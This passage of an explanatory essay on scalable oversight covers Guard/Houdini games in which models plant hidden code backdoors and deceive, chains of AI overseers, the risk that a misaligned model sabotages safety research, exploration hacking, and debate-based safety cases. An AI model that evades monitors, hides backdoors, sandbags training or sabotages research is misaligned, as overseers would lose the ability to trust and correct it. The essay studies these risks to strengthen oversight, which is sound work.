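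However, that pattern may not continue. The more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no better hidden. Once every model can write a working backdoor, this advantage may stop growing. The rules also favor a suspicious Guard. One that flagged every program would always win, and the scoring ignores false alarms, which matter in practice.

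### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success.

Splitting a large gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds opportunities to fail. For example, suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability, each point of general capability adds one point to either role, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

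| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, extra steps would not help.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a general gap of 400 points and with the best number of steps for each game, the chance of success is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who chose sides at random would win half of her debates, so Debate's much higher figure is barely above chance.

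These estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. The calculation assumes the lines stay straight past that range, although the researchers' theory predicts they eventually flatten. If the Guards' line flattens first, the estimates are too high, and if Houdini's does, they are too low. The slopes also depend on the questions. In Debate, judges improved with general capability on three sets but hardly at all on a fourth.

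Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. If the same few weaknesses decide every step, failures will tend to occur together, and the chain will succeed more often than the product of the probabilities. In the four-step example, perfect correlation would raise the chance of success from 33% to 76%. On the other hand, a system might pass a step with a small flaw that makes it a worse overseer. It would then succeed less often at the next step than the models in the experiment, which started fresh in each game.

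After a Guard catches one attack by finding a backdoor, a developer would still have to correct the attacking system and confirm that the correction worked before trusting it to oversee anything. The chain also depends on this step, which the games do not measure. In addition, the researchers told the models to deceive, and a system that had learned deception in training might do it better.

An experimenter could test the multiplication with existing models. She would have one model supervise the training of a second, and the second supervise the training of a third, on tasks with an answer key hidden from all three. She could then compare the third model's performance with what she had predicted from separate tests of each step.

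Even when oversight is very reliable, the chance that it has never failed shrinks with each test. Engels and colleagues propose measuring this as a half-life, the time it takes for that chance to fall to one half. With a 1% failure rate and one critical test a month, the half-life is 69 months. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it is over 500 years, but establishing that rate by testing alone would take the 30,000 trials calculated above.

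### Whether each generation can oversee the next

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks the hard part of the problem hasn't arrived yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that overseeing a system smarter than its overseers is difficult because they have no way to get ground truth. But people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing it directly. AI assistance was useful for long, complicated transcripts because the models were doing a lot, not because people couldn't follow it.

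If this is right, past success with assisted evaluation is evidence that assistance helps when there is too much work to review, but much weaker evidence about what happens when reviewers cannot understand the work. It also means that developers can still compare assisted verdicts with careful unassisted ones, though the decline of human code review suggests that they may not.

A commenter on the post replied that the gap can be crossed in steps, because an aligned generation of AI can help align the next, which is only slightly more capable. The commenter added that the new model is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so the developer can instill good values early and preserve them. They compared this to mathematical induction. The first case was an existing model they considered well aligned, and they cited the 2022 sandwiching trial as evidence that the next step works.

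That trial only weakly supports the induction step. The participants recovered a little more than half of the gap to expert accuracy, and nobody had trained their assistant to deceive them. They also did not train the model, so the trial could not show whether oversight produces a system fit to oversee its successor. Mathematical induction requires a step that never fails, but this step could fail, and even a 1% chance of failure in each generation accumulates.

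Hubinger agreed that this is the main plan and that it has a reasonable chance of working, but he worried that progress is exponential, so the gap between successive models may keep growing. Another commenter objected that this depends on how capability is measured. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena have risen roughly linearly.

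The games suggest that the outcome depends on how general capability translates into skill at overseeing and at evading oversight, so neither scale is enough to settle the question. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill rose faster with general capability than the Guard's did, so equal steps in general capability would leave each new Guard worse off than the last. In Debate, the opposite would happen. A developer would therefore need to measure both rates on the kind of work she wants to oversee, and do so again with each generation.

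A failure at one step could also be hard to repair later. Hubinger's main worry is that a misaligned model might sabotage safety research and so pass its goals on to its successor, even if it was far from able to take over by itself. The next overseer would then share those goals, and people could not rely on its favorable evaluations.

Hubinger proposes preparing with model organisms, AI systems that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that the name comes from biology, where it refers to fruit flies and other easily studied species. Because the researchers know what is wrong with the system, they can check whether an oversight method finds or fixes it. Hubinger suspects that the best evidence for a future training method will have to come from careful tests like these, done beforehand.

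This extends the method of planted errors from single outputs to whole systems, and it has a similar weakness. A method that finds misalignment that researchers knew how to create may miss misalignment that arises by accident. Hubinger notes that the misaligned behavior seen so far was easy to detect, partly because models wrote out their intentions in their reasoning, and he expects later systems to hide it better.

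### Estimating accuracy without full answers

Sometimes a developer can avoid extrapolating by collecting weaker evidence about the hard tasks themselves. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that a specialist who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out an answer. A cardiologist might not know what disease a patient has but be sure it isn't a heart disease.

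Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For each question, the experimenter picks one specialist at random and asks her only whether the answer in her field is correct. If she says yes, the experimenter knows the correct answer, and if she says no, the experimenter can rule out that option. The experimenter then checks how often the AI avoids the options that were ruled out.

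An AI that is right always avoids the eliminated option. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, so it hits the eliminated one with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the AI's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the eliminated option, then

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if an AI chooses the eliminated option on 8% of four-option questions, it is wrong on about 3 × 8% = 24% of them. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 76%, even though nobody has identified which of its answers were right.

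Eliminations give a less precise estimate than the same number of full answers. It takes 1 + (K − 2)/A eliminations to match the precision of one full answer. In the example, about 360 eliminations give the same precision as 100 full answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the experimenter would need about 7,100.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several sets of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, estimates from 300 eliminations averaged 77.0% over three runs, compared with 78.0% from all the full answers. A single run had a standard deviation of about 8 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, eliminations alone gave 10.8%, while full answers gave 19.4%, and the standard deviation was 16 points. Combining a few full answers with many eliminations was usually more stable than using either alone.

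The researchers generated the eliminations in these tests from the known answers, using the same random rule that the formula assumes, instead of having specialists make them. The results therefore confirm the mathematics and show how much the estimates vary, but they don't show how accurately specialists would rule options out.

Even a low error rate among specialists could greatly distort the estimate. Suppose there are four options, the AI is right 95% of the time, and specialists reject the correct answer in their own field 5% of the time but never accept a wrong one. The formula would then put the AI's accuracy at about 90%, doubling its apparent error rate. Accepting a wrong answer is a more dangerous mistake. If the answer is convincing enough to fool the one specialist whose field it belongs to, she confirms it, and the experimenter counts the AI as right.

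So the method assumes that specialists can recognize wrong answers in their own fields, instead of assuming that tested and untested tasks are similar. This assumption is plausible for a medical diagnosis. Yin and colleagues suggest that the method could also work for a software fault, if the engineers responsible for each component can rule it out as the source. The assumption is less plausible for a research proposal, which has no fixed list of possible answers and may be wrong because of how its parts fit together. And because the formula estimates only overall accuracy, a developer still would not know which proposals to act on.

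### Which premises of a safety case experiments can support

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This forces the developer to state every premise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

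In their scenario, the developer trains the agent through debate. The agent then works for perhaps 12 hours in an isolated data center, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a research paper. A version of the model trained to check papers debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. The developer also resets the data center after each run and keeps training the agent during use.

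The argument depends on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence that tests could provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the agent is not avoiding better strategies on purpose |
| Playing well means being mostly honest | Trial debates show how often human judges are right on checkable questions | Evidence about other questions, and a proof that the debate rules work |
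| The agent does not become much less honest in use | Checks that continued training is set up correctly | Protection where one mistake is too many |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that errors do not add up across runs |

Experiments on assisted evaluation are most directly relevant to the second claim. In mathematics, for example, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers and look for systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to questions without known answers, where the only available check is whether judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

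Accuracy figures alone can't establish the first claim, because an agent might deliberately never try a strategy that training would reward, such as a counterargument it does not want people to know about. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and its results could look just like those of finished training. For example, the plateau in Google DeepMind's debate experiment could mean that the agent had nothing left to learn or that it was holding back. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for telling these apart, including training the opponent further to see whether it can beat the agent, but they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

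Other parts of the second claim need mathematics. The debate rules must give nearly the same verdicts as an impossibly long debate that explores every argument and counterargument. They must also defeat obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find. The rules that Buhl and colleagues had in mind work only if small changes in the debaters' probability estimates do not change the verdict. The sketch gives no evidence for this premise but lists it as something to test. If the premise is false, the debate returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

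The fourth claim shows how much can depend on how errors are distributed. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per run, 1% of all its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, about one run in 25,000 will contain ten or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes ten bad actions in the fifth also averages 1%, and it sabotages 20% of its runs. A test that measures only the average error rate cannot distinguish these two agents.

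Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. The argument also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable, because continued training can correct an agent only after it has made a mistake. When the stakes are higher, a developer would need evidence that the agent behaves well the first time it encounters a new situation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment depart from practice in established safety-critical industries, because AI developers use them after development to justify deployment. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For assisted evaluation, following that practice would mean identifying before training which of the system's tasks nobody will be able to check, and limiting the harm a wrong verdict on those tasks could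 do.
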